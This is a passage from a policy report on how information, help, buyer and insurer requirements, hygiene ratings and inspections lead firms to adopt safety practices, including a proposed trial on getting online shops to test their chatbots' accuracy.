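
The German website owners had to act only once to comply, and about 95% of the sites that had complied still did when the researchers checked again seven months after the trial. A chatbot, however, needs regular retesting, and this routine can lapse, as many of the new practices did at the Indian textile plants.

The fix also took only ten minutes. Under the adoption condition, even a small expected fine can outweigh that much work, but testing a chatbot could cost the heater firm $2,000 to $8,000. So a letter that gets an owner to change a setting may do little to get a firm to test its chatbot. The weak results for cookie notices also suggest this, though poor delivery explains much of the weakness.

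Many of the websites belonged to individuals or small businesses, so the person who opened the letter could often decide what to do. In a larger organisation, the letter might reach a team with its own reasons not to act. German owners may also have been unusually nervous. Competitors there can send a business a formal warning and bill it for the cost, and the press had predicted a wave of such warnings under the new privacy law.

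### A comparable trial for AI deployers

Soldner's experiment is a useful starting point for a trial with AI deployers because it varied information and help separately. The trial could recruit online shops that have a public chatbot and a published returns policy. Researchers would ask each chatbot 300 questions, compare the answers with the policy, and keep only the shops whose chatbots got at least 10% wrong.

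One group would receive nothing until the trial ended. The other four would each receive a list of ten wrong answers. One of the four would get only the list, one would also be offered a reward, one would also be offered free help from a tester, and one would be offered both. The reward would be $1,500 for each shop whose chatbot improved, because researchers can't change a shop's legal liability. Comparing the groups would show the effects of a stronger incentive and a lower cost of testing, both separately and together.

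The table shows the predicted net gain from testing for a shop that bears a fifth of the harm, based on the figures from the heater firm example. The predictions assume that free help cuts the cost of testing from $8,000 to $2,000 for a shop without skilled staff and leaves the cost unchanged for a shop with skilled staff.

| What the shop receives | Skilled staff | No skilled staff |
|---|---|---|
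| List of errors | −$1,000 | −$7,000 |
| List and reward | +$500 | −$5,500 |
| List and free help | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| List, reward and free help | +$500 | +$500 |

If the list alone led many shops to test, they had probably underestimated their error rate.

The outcome should be the chatbot's error rate on 300 questions that the shop has never seen, because a shop could correct the ten listed answers in an hour without testing anything else. Researchers would count a shop as improved if its error rate had halved after three months, and would check again after a year to see whether the improvement had lasted. Using only 100 questions would be risky, because a chatbot with an unchanged error rate of 10% would get five or fewer wrong about 6% of the time by luck.

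A standard formula gives the number of shops needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

> shops per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of shops that improve in the two groups being compared. If 20% improve with the list alone and 30% with the list and free help, each group needs about 290 shops, or 1,450 in all. If half the shops never read the message, the difference shrinks to five points and each group needs about 1,090. Letters and phone calls would therefore be worth their extra cost. Each group would need about 650 shops to show whether the two offers together achieve ten points more than the sum of their separate effects.

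Shops that share a vendor complicate the calculation. If one shop complains and the vendor repairs the chatbot for everyone, shops in the control group will improve too. Stock and colleagues encountered this problem when a single repair to a shared script fixed nine websites at once. Researchers could avoid it by putting all of a vendor's customers in the same group, but the trial would then need 1.9 times as many shops, assuming ten shops per vendor and a correlation of 0.1 between their results.

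Some faults are too serious to leave unreported for the sake of a control group. Hennig and colleagues never assigned schools, hospitals or doctors to their control group. In a chatbot trial, researchers would have to warn any shop whose chatbot revealed a customer's address, and exclude that shop from the comparison.

The free help would be the most expensive part. Maass and colleagues spent about €5,000 on postage, but giving $6,000 worth of help to each of the 580 shops in the two groups offered it could cost $3.5 million. Finding enough testers would also be difficult, since even Singapore's programme has supported far fewer tests. A first trial would probably have to offer something cheaper, such as a set of model questions and half a day with a tester.

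## Buyers and insurers that demand security controls

A supplier that ignores a buyer's security requirement can lose the contract, whereas a German website owner who ignored a letter about a privacy setting usually lost nothing. Since 2014, the British government has required many of its suppliers to hold a security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and some private buyers and insurers now ask for it too. In the adoption condition, such a demand raises the commercial gain from a safety practice, so it can lead a firm to adopt the practice even if the firm bears little of the harm from a breach.

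### What the certificate requires

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) run the scheme through a company called IASME. The scheme aims to stop common, unsophisticated attacks, which the NCSC compares to a thief checking whether a front door is unlocked. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* describes five controls, shown here with examples for the heater firm.

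| Control | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Filter traffic between the internet and the firm's network | Block outside access to the stock computer |
| Secure configuration | Leave attackers as few ways in as possible | Replace default passwords and remove unused programs |
| User access control | Limit what each person can open | Keep warehouse staff out of the customer database |
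| Malware protection | Stop harmful software from running | Install antivirus software on every laptop |
| Security update management | Close known flaws | Install security fixes within 14 days |

At the basic level, the firm fills in a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the price at £320 to £600 plus VAT, depending on the firm's size. The heater firm, with 40 staff, would pay £440. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Forensic Control (2026), which sells these assessments, charges £1,600 plus VAT for a firm with 10 to 49 users.

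IASME pays an assessor a basic fee of £195 for a small firm that applies through its website (fee schedule by Philpott, Reeves and Cross, 2020, revised May 2026). This leaves little room for investigation. In April 2026, IASME made the marking stricter for firms that fail to use multi-factor authentication (MFA) or install updates promptly, according to its *Important Update*.

Most of the cost of Cyber Essentials comes on top of the certification fee. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023) put the average total at £4,941 across organisations of all sizes, including consultants and new equipment. Of the current and former certificate holders surveyed, 38% did not find the controls easy to meet. The smallest organisations struggled with cost, time and expertise, while large ones had to make complicated networks compliant. Two-thirds needed help, most often from the body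 that certified them. A firm that buys the certificate therefore also gets some of the expertise it lacks, although a few interviewees doubted that the same company should both advise and assess a firm.

### Why firms certify

In the 2023 evaluation, 34% of organisations said their main reason for first certifying was a public sector contract that required it. DSIT also surveyed 74 organisations that had never held the certificate. Of these, 64% had not heard of it before the survey, so many could not have weighed its costs and benefits. When asked what would make them consider certifying, 58% chose a contract they wanted and 47% chose a customer's requirement. The sample is small and the respondents were not committing to certify, but their answers fit the reasons that certificate holders gave.

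A larger survey in late 2023 produced a similar result. In DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 35% of 606 current and former certificate holders said they certified because of a contract, and another 17% because a customer required it. Only 16% certified mainly to improve their own security, and the share was 9% among organisations with fewer than ten staff.

Firms also give a reason each time they apply, and these records show less outside pressure. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reports the government's figures. The 2025–26 percentages in the table below come from adding up its four quarters.

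| Main reason | First certificate, survey in late 2023 | All certificates, July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A contract required it | 35% | 24% |
| A customer required it | 17% | No longer recorded |
| To reassure customers | 19% | 40% |
| To improve security | 16% | 30% |
| An insurer required it | Not listed separately | 2% |

The two columns measure different things. Nearly three-quarters of the certificates issued in the latest quarter were renewals, and a firm that first certified to win a contract may later renew to reassure its other customers. CyberSmart also points out that a firm reassuring its customers may be responding to pressure that isn't written into a contract. Still, the records suggest that the surveys' headline figure overstates how much of the scheme now depends on explicit requirements.

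A firm's own experience of attacks often gives it little reason to spend thousands of pounds on certification. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), businesses that had suffered a breach or attack reported a median cost of £0 for the most disruptive one. Even the 95th percentile was £4,000, less than the average certification spending of £4,941. A contract that brings in £10,000 of profit easily covers that spending. The survey probably misses some rare disasters, though, and the government puts the average cost of a significant attack at almost £195,000. For that loss alone to justify the spending, certification would have to cut the yearly chance of such an attack by about 2.5 percentage points.

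### Buyers' demands and take-up

In the survey DSIT ran between August and December 2025, only 17% of British businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, and 5% said they held the certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of large businesses that required it of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26%, and the share of small businesses that said they held it rose from 5% to 12%.

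Buyers' demands may well be leading more suppliers to certify, but probably by less than the survey suggests. CyberSmart calculates that certificates issued to small firms rose from 6.2% to 7.4% of all small firms in the year to June 2026, a much smaller change than in the survey. Only 155 large businesses answered the survey, and some respondents may not have known whether their organisation was certified.

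Firms can also have the controls without being certified. About 24% of businesses told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas, nearly five times the share that said they were certified. If a buyer or insurer requires certification, these firms can end up paying for a certificate without changing their security, although some might not pass an assessment because they reported their own controls in the survey.

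Only 15% of businesses formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials supply chain playbook* notes that people often blame buyers' lack of capacity, capability and tools. A common certificate makes checking faster. Certificate holders in the 2024 evaluation estimated that they spent 264 minutes vetting a supplier without the certificate, and 58 minutes less if the supplier had it. These are rough estimates from people already in the scheme, but they show how a certificate can ease the buyer's lack of capacity as well as give the supplier an incentive.

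The government has had less success when it merely asks large companies to demand the certificate. In October 2025, ministers wrote to the heads of the 350 largest companies on the London stock market with this request, which they later turned into a voluntary pledge. The *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) gives signatories two months to register for a tool that checks suppliers' certificates. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reports that fewer than 15 of the 350 had signed when the pledge was launched. Some of the others may already make stricter demands. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told The Record he expected most of them to meet an equivalent standard already.

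Government contracts leave suppliers less choice. *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*, the current procurement note, requires suppliers that need the certificate to renew it every year until the contract ends.

### A requirement for 2,800 firms

St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, sells its products through more than 2,800 independent advice firms, which range in size from one or two people to more than 300. It required all of them to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. The company's head of cyber security, Matthew Smith, said in an interview published by IASME that more than 1,600 firms went through certification in six months.

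Few two-person advice firms employ a security specialist, yet many met the stricter standard once a company they depended on required it. They could choose from more than 300 certification bodies, so the market already had the capacity to serve them. The lack of in-house skill evidently didn't make certification impossible, but it may have made it too expensive to be worth buying without that requirement.

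St. James's Place also gave firms a lot of help. It ran training, webinars and regional events, set up a website about the programme and used assessors' feedback to make the process easier. Smith said the company wanted firms to understand the risk rather than feel that it had imposed a formality on them. Because the programme changed incentives, capacity and information together, nobody can tell how many firms would have certified with only the requirement or only the help.

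Smith reported that security incidents had fallen by around 80% since 2023 and attributed the fall to the controls. The company required every partner to have the certificate, so the fall can't be explained only by careful firms volunteering. But IASME, which runs the scheme and benefits from its success, doesn't provide a comparison group, say how many incidents there were or define an incident. Training alone could have prevented some attacks, and the number of attacks can change from year to year for other reasons.

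### Whether certified firms are safer

The five controls block many known attacks. DSIT cites work by Jose Such and colleagues (2015), who judged that the controls dealt with 99% of the 200 internet-exploitable vulnerabilities they examined. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the vulnerabilities found and partly dealt with another 29%. These results are for controls that are in place and working, which a self-assessment cannot guarantee.

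Officials also cite insurance claims. The NCSC reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer claims. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80%. Neither figure measures the effect of certification itself. If careful firms made a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 5%, and only careful firms certified, certified firms would make 80% fewer claims even if certification changed nothing.

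The government can't easily settle this with its own records. Narayan (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that his department held no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year.

Certificate holders gave mixed evidence on whether the requirement improved their security. When asked how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of ten. If they were right, the requirement mostly led them to certify work they would have done anyway. DSIT suspects they were overconfident, and some interviews support that. One large company said that without the scheme, nobody would have been monitoring its 500 to 600 machines that were near the end of their working lives. Others described certification as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

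### How an insurer can change the decision

Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of an attack, such as restoring systems, hiring lawyers and compensating customers. An insurer can charge careless firms more or make certain controls a condition of cover. It can also scan a client's internet-facing systems for faults and provide specialists to advise on repairs. It is therefore one of the few organisations with both a reason to press firms to improve and a way to help them.

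Insurance can also weaken a firm's reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. In the version of the example where the heater firm has skilled staff and bears a fifth of the harm from its chatbot, its expected loss is $2,000 a year. Testing would cost $2,000 and halve that loss, saving $1,000. Suppose the firm buys full cover for $2,600, which includes the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer charges every firm the same price, testing no longer saves the heater firm anything.

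A discount can restore the incentive. If the insurer charges $1,300 to firms that test, the heater firm saves $1,300 by testing, which is still less than the $2,000 cost. But the insurer could write a standard set of tests once and share it with all its clients. If that cut the firm's staff cost to $1,000, the discount and the shared tests together would leave the firm $300 better off, though neither would be enough alone.

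An insurer saves money only by preventing losses it has agreed to pay. If customers bear the other four-fifths of the harm and have no claim against the firm, the insurer will not offer the firm a discount for preventing that harm. Refusing cover can have a larger effect than a discount if the firm needs insurance to win a contract, because the firm could also lose the contract.

### What insurers' demands have achieved

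Insurers directly account for about 2% of Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026. This share is a poor measure of their influence because they can ask for the controls without the certificate. One charity told DSIT that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. Another had never found the standard very useful but was considering the Plus level because insurers were beginning to ask for it.

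Insurers made their clearest attempt to raise security standards after heavy losses from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices sharply, and many began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA). More firms then adopted MFA, but the attacks had also frightened firms directly, and software suppliers were making MFA easier to use. Without comparable firms whose insurers did not require MFA, it is hard to say how much insurers contributed to the increase.

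Recent British figures are just as hard to interpret. The share of businesses using MFA rose from 40% to 47% in a year, while the share with some form of cyber insurance rose from 45% to 47%, so growth in the number of insured firms can't account for much of the change. Stricter terms for firms that already had cover could have contributed, as could requirements from buyers and software suppliers such as Snowflake.

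Insurers can't demand security controls from firms that don't buy cyber insurance. Among businesses without it, 39% told DSIT they were not aware of it and 34% said it was not a budgetary priority. Only 10% of businesses had a specialist cyber policy. Most insured businesses had cyber cover only as part of a wider policy, which may involve fewer questions about security than a specialist one.

Some firms value an insurer's help more than the payout. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business bought cover mainly because the person responsible for security worked alone and wanted professional advice. Insurance gives such a firm access to expertise it couldn't employ full-time.

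Insurers often rely on what applicants tell them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication (MFA). After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used MFA to protect its firewall but not its other systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The prospect of losing cover gives firms a reason to answer accurately, but in this case Travelers checked the answer after the attack. An external scan can find an exposed login page or outdated software, but it usually can't show whether staff need a second proof of identity to reach an internal server.

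Competition can also loosen insurers' demands. If one insurer requires a costly control and another does not, a broker can take the client to the second. The strict insurer can keep its clients only if the control prevents enough claims to let it charge less, and it needs good data to know whether it does. After 2022, insurers competed harder for business and prices began to fall, which made refusing a careless applicant more expensive.

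### How insurers treat AI

Most ordinary business insurance policies were written before companies used chatbots, and many neither include nor exclude harm caused by AI. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time, and the requests do not show how many policies exclude AI liabilities.

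An insurance exclusion leaves the deployer to bear the loss, which strengthens its incentive to take care if it notices the clause. But the exclusion applies equally to firms that test thoroughly and firms that have never tested, and it helps neither. A firm might respond by testing, using less AI, or hoping that nothing goes wrong.

Other insurers sell cover that depends on an assessment. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and its own specialists examine the systems first. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first measures how well a system works, and the policy can pay if performance later falls far enough. A drop from 95% to 85% in a chatbot's rate of correct answers might qualify, for example. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits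 against its own standard.

This kind of insurance gives a firm a reason to test and someone to do the testing. It seems to suit the heater firm's vendor better than the heater firm itself, because the vendor can spread the cost of an assessment over all its clients. The heater firm could then ask to see the results, but it would still need its own local evaluation.

### Whether buyers ask for evaluation results

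No one seems to have published a count of how many corporate buyers ask AI suppliers for evaluation results. Deng and colleagues' review showed that such requests can influence a supplier, but British buyers are undemanding even about ordinary software. Only 22% of businesses told DSIT that they considered cyber security to a large extent when buying software. Another 38% said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies.

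A medium-sized wholesale or retail business pointed out that a new customer database did not support MFA, but chose to buy it anyway. When customers buy a product despite a known fault, the supplier has little reason to pay for a fix.

Buyers have only begun to manage the risks of their own AI systems. DSIT found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or actively considering AI. Of these businesses, 24% had cyber security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no such plans. These practices need not include evaluation, so probably fewer than 24% could interpret a supplier's test results.

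A buyer that asks only "Do you evaluate your system?" will probably be told yes. It would learn more by asking for the error rate, some of the test cases, the date of the test and the version of the model tested. A large bank can employ someone to read the answers, but smaller buyers would need a certificate that summarises them reliably.

### Missing loss records and agreed controls

An insurer can't set a fair discount for testing without knowing how much testing reduces claims. Suppose that 2% of untested chatbots and 1% of tested ones lead to a claim each year. An insurer would need about 2,300 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year, by the formula used for the proposed trial of online shops. Even if the insurer found a difference, the reason might be that firms that test are more careful in other ways. Many of the firms would also be using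 a different model by the time the insurer had its answer.

Insurance claims over AI failures may also arrive all at once. An insurer can cover thousands of kitchen fires because they rarely happen on the same day. If a faulty update makes one vendor's chatbot reveal customers' addresses, every shop that uses it could make a claim that week. An insurer may respond by setting a low limit on what it will pay, leaving the shops to cover the rest of their losses.

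Even in conventional cyber security, experts don't fully agree on which controls to demand. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government to align Cyber Essentials with insurers' standards, starting with backups, which are not one of its five controls. Narayan (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, replied that the government was encouraging insurers and brokers to have proportionate conversations about cyber risk. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims and found that fewer incidents were more strongly associated with setting up systems securely than with multi-factor authentication, the control insurers were best known for demanding.

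For AI systems, insurers and buyers could start with controls that are easy to check. They could require that a chatbot open an order only after the customer supplies matching details, and that the firm keep records of conversations and be able to switch the system off. An assessor could test all three in an afternoon without knowing the returns policy. Judging the quality of the firm's own evaluation would take much longer, and a £195 assessment would not allow enough time for it.

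## Food hygiene and workplace safety: advice, inspection and public ratings

A Cyber Essentials assessor usually marks a questionnaire and may never visit the firm. Food and workplace inspectors visit in person to check fridge temperatures and look for missing machine guards, often at firms smaller than the heater seller. Governments also offer many of these firms free advice. Researchers have studied the advice and inspections, but nobody has yet been able to do the same for AI deployers.

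### Safety plans for small kitchens

British food law requires caterers to do something similar to a local evaluation. Some rules are fixed, such as the requirement for hot and cold water at hand basins. Others leave the owner to identify and control the steps at which food could become dangerous, a method called hazard analysis. Suppose a café serves chicken curry. Raw chicken can carry harmful bacteria, so the owner marks cooking as a critical step and requires the middle of the meat to stay at 70°C for two minutes. She gives staff a thermometer to check this and decides what they should do if the meat is too cool. She does the same for chilling and reheating, and reviews the plan whenever the menu changes.

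In *Risk Regulation and Compliance*, Hutter and Amodu (2008) call this enforced self-regulation. The government sets broad standards, each business works out how to meet them, and an inspector checks the result. They think this approach best suits large, well-informed companies with plenty of resources, but most caterers are small.

In 2005 the Food Standards Agency introduced *Safer food, better business*, a free pack that does much of the analysis for small caterers. Its sheets cover cross-contamination, cleaning, chilling and cooking. Each describes a safe method, explains why it matters and leaves space for the owner to write down how the kitchen does it. The pack also includes a diary for daily checks, in which staff mainly record problems. A free pack can help a café more than a free testing tool can help the heater firm, because the safe cooking temperature for chicken is the same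 in every kitchen, but returns policies differ from shop to shop.

Having a plan doesn't guarantee safe food. Hutter and Amodu wrote their paper for a public inquiry into a 2005 E. coli outbreak in South Wales. The outbreak infected more than 150 people, many of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy. The inquiry traced it to a butcher who had used one machine to pack both raw and cooked meat. He had also falsified records, and inspectors had visited his premises before the outbreak.

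### Waiting for the inspector

For *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (2006), Yapp and Fairman studied about 80 catering businesses in England and Wales before the free pack existed. They interviewed the owners, but also read the local authority's inspection records and checked each kitchen themselves, so they did not have to rely on what owners told them.

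| Barrier the researchers found | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Little motivation to deal with food safety | All but one |
| No effective management system | 84% |
| Distrust of the rules or the inspectors | 83% |
| Lack of knowledge | 62% |
| Lack of time | 54% |
| Unaware of problems until an inspector raised them | About a third |
| Lack of money | About 20% |

Yapp and Fairman concluded that complaints about time and money mostly reflected the low priority that owners gave to food safety. For example, a fifth of the businesses blamed their failings on a shortage of builders, but further questioning revealed that these owners had made little effort to find a builder.

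The researchers found few, if any, of the calculating rule-breakers that Kagan and Scholz described, and put most of the businesses in the badly organised group. Many owners thought the rules were pointless because they didn't understand the reasons for them. One publican checked the temperature of food with a finger. Owners who didn't realise that they handled high-risk food saw no need to control its temperature. In these cases, the low priority that looks like an incentive barrier came from a lack of knowledge, and owners facing a bigger fine would still not have known which foods were dangerous.

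Three-quarters of the businesses felt a legal duty to comply, even though owners generally thought formal enforcement was rare or did not know how common it was. But they did not look for problems themselves. Hutter and Amodu report that Fairman and Yapp, in related work published in 2004 and 2005, found that small firms took compliance to mean "doing all they were told to at an inspection, or advisory visit". A bakery that had been told to fit fly screens had not done so by the next inspection, and nobody mentioned it.

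A quarter of the businesses had never heard of hazard analysis. A third of the rest had a written safety plan, but only half of these had ever reviewed it, so about one business in eight had a plan it had reviewed. Businesses had usually needed help from inspectors or consultants to write the plans, often in the form of a checklist, and owners then saw the plan as the inspector's responsibility. A company that deploys AI could treat a ready-made set of test questions the same way. Businesses that had attended seminars or received advisory visits followed more of the rules, though they may have been more motivated from the start.

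*Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, found that all the small hairdressers studied in England believed they complied with safety law, but actual compliance ranged from 19.5% to 61%. Face-to-face contact improved compliance most, and visitors did not need the power to punish. For example, local college staff who arranged trainees' placements changed some of the salons' practices.

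### Hygiene ratings in Wales and England

Inspectors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland give food businesses a hygiene rating from 0 to 5. The Food Standards Agency encourages businesses in England to display their ratings, but the law requires it in Wales and Northern Ireland. Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025) compares what businesses said about displaying their ratings with what auditors saw on visits.

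| | England | Northern Ireland | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display compulsory since | Voluntary | October 2016 | November 2013 |
| Businesses that said they clearly displayed their rating | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| Businesses where auditors found a rating on display | 72% | 90% | 94% |

The share of English food businesses that said they displayed their hygiene rating sticker was 14 percentage points higher than the share that did, even though any customer can check for the sticker. Companies' survey answers about how well they test their AI systems could easily be less accurate.

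English businesses that did not display the sticker most often said they had nowhere suitable to put it, but when asked what would encourage them to display it, they most often said a higher rating. An early study, described in WiredGov's *Research published on voluntary display of hygiene ratings*, found that 56% of English businesses rated 4 or 5 displayed their rating, compared with 12% of those with lower ratings. Putting up a free sticker takes no expertise, so many of the businesses that didn't were presumably hiding a poor result.

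In theory, a legal requirement to display ratings would be unnecessary if customers assumed the worst of any café without a sticker. Businesses rated 4 would then display their stickers to avoid being mistaken for a 3, and so on down the scale. The English figures suggest that too few customers make this assumption.

The requirement has clearly increased display, but its effect on hygiene is much less certain. A report published by the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, calls compulsory display a success. It found that the share of Welsh businesses with the top rating had risen by 21 percentage points, and that 95% now had a rating of at least 3. However, this rise does not show how much ratings would have improved without the law. If England's share of top-rated businesses had risen by 15 points over the same period, for example, compulsory display would account for only about six of the 21.

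Wales also had more inspectors relative to its number of food businesses. The Caterer reports that Wales had 5.5 food hygiene officers for every 1,000 food establishments in 2019/20, while England had 2.9. More frequent or thorough visits could have improved Welsh kitchens whether or not they displayed their ratings, but could also have lowered the ratings by uncovering more faults. In a 2025 survey by the Food Standards Agency, 71% of the Welsh businesses had a rating of 5, below the average of 77% across the three countries. That doesn't show that compulsory display failed, because Welsh businesses may have started from a lower level.

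Local authority officers in England told the Food Standards Agency that voluntary display weakens the incentive to comply. Their view is supported by the fact that businesses with good ratings display them more often than businesses with poor ones. To measure how display rules affect hygiene, researchers would need to follow similar businesses in England and Wales from before 2013 and account for differences in inspections.

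### The dispute over Los Angeles restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display, with an A for at least 90 points out of 100. In the best-known study of hygiene ratings, published in 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen and that restaurants' revenue had become more sensitive to hygiene. They also used hospital records to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had cut admissions for food poisoning by about 20%.

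Daniel Ho and two colleagues disputed the health result in 2019, after extending the hospital data and adding illnesses that doctors had to report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. They also found the same apparent benefit when they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants.

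The reanalysis removes the main evidence that grading prevented illness, but restaurants may still have responded to the cards. They had a commercial reason to seek an A, and their scores did rise. Cleaner kitchens could explain some of that rise, as could inspectors' reluctance to give a B to a restaurant that missed an A by one or two points. Even where kitchens did improve, they may have fixed faults that seldom make anyone ill.

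### Random inspections of workplaces

Studies of workplace safety have a better measure of harm, because injured workers claim compensation. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. It matched each chosen workplace with one in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in size.

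The researchers used compensation claims because employers' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller records, so an inspection can raise the number of logged injuries even if the workplace has become safer. A deployer that starts monitoring its chatbot will have the same problem, since it will find errors it used to miss.

The results are from Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

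| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | Significant at the 1% level |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years. The study gives fairly good evidence that inspections did not cause many job losses, but it could easily have missed a fall in sales of several per cent. About 4% of the inspected firms and 6% of the others had closed by 2006, a difference that could be due to chance.

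These workplaces averaged $25,253 a year in compensation costs, so a 26% cut would save an employer and its insurer about $6,600 a year. Employers may not have fixed the hazards before an inspection because repairs cost more than their share of the saving, which would be an incentive barrier, or because they hadn't noticed the hazards. The study did not measure repair costs, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

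A much larger study found a smaller effect at first. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes an analysis of 13,251 of these workplaces by the same three researchers. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance about 7% of the time. But OSHA did not inspect a fifth of the chosen workplaces in that period, and it later inspected about a quarter of the others, which would have made the two groups more alike.

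The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. It also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces where an inspection would do the most good. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect of inspections or warning letters, though it could not rule out a modest one. Together, these studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, probably closer to a few per cent of them than to a quarter.

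### Free advice for small employers

American employers can also have a consultant, rather than an inspector, check their workplace for hazards. OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program* has offered these free, confidential visits since 1975, through state agencies and universities. An employer qualifies if it has fewer than 250 employees at the site and no more than 500 in total, according to *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)* (Juras, Honnef and colleagues, 2015). The consultant recommends repairs and reviews how the firm manages safety, but cannot fine the employer. OSHA will not make a routine inspection during the visit.

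As a condition of the visit, the employer must fix any serious hazard by an agreed date. If it doesn't, the consultant has to report the hazard to OSHA's inspectors, though such reports seem to be rare. Some employers pay a private consultant instead. Juras and colleagues suggest that these employers may wrongly fear that a free visit will attract an inspector, or may want advice that they are free to ignore.

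The programme makes about 20,000 visits a year, far more than Singapore's testing scheme but few for a country with millions of small employers. One reason is that many employers don't ask. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Effect of Marketing on Demand for OSHA's On-site Consultation Program* (2016) reports a randomised trial in which researchers posted brochures to employers three times, a month apart. Over six months, 2.0% of these employers requested a visit, compared with 1.1% of those that received nothing. Messages based on psychological theory worked no better than OSHA's ordinary brochure, and follow-up emails made no detectable difference.

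Nearly doubling the number of requests is a good result for a brochure, and it shows that some employers had lacked only information or a reminder. But 98% of the employers that received one still did not ask for free help. Some had probably dealt with their hazards already, and others may have thrown the brochure away unread. The rest either thought the danger was too small to bother with or were put off by the obligation to make repairs.

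Juras and colleagues tested a stronger message on 7,888 workplaces with high injury rates. OSHA randomly chose most of them to receive a letter warning that their injury rate was high and that an inspector might visit. The letter also told smaller employers about the free consultations. Among workplaces with fewer than 250 employees, 10.6% of those assigned a letter requested a consultation, compared with 8.8% of the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the letter had no effect. If the letter did have an effect, the threat of inspection may have led some firms to use free help they would otherwise have ignored, or managers may have responded to learning how dangerous their workplace was.

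### Whether the advice prevents injuries

Washington State, which runs its own safety agency, has compared injury claims at workplaces that received an inspection, a consultation or neither. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries (2018) reports that its studies of 1999 to 2008, taken together, gave strong evidence that both kinds of visit reduced claims. Consultations were particularly effective in industries such as construction, where work sites keep changing. *10-year study* (Hosier, 2012) reports that claims fell by 4.3% more at fixed workplaces with an inspection than at those without one.

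Several of the single-year studies found no significant effect for workplaces that received only a consultation, perhaps because there were too few visits to detect one. The larger problem is that employers choose to request a consultation, and those who do may already have decided to make the workplace safer, so claims might have fallen anyway. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned consultations and measured injuries, as researchers did for inspections, so the evidence that free advice works is weaker than the evidence for inspections, even if the advice is just as useful.

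### Inspection as threat and instruction

Inspectors can fine a firm, but they also point out what is wrong with the building. This may have been the most useful part of the visit for the caterers who waited to be told what to do. Levine acknowledges in a footnote to his testimony that inspected firms may have improved because the inspector gave them information or because the visit made them more aware of safety. The random inspections therefore show that inspection works, but not that weak incentives had been the barrier. A review by Safe Work Australia concluded that very little is known about how and why regulators' interventions affect compliance.

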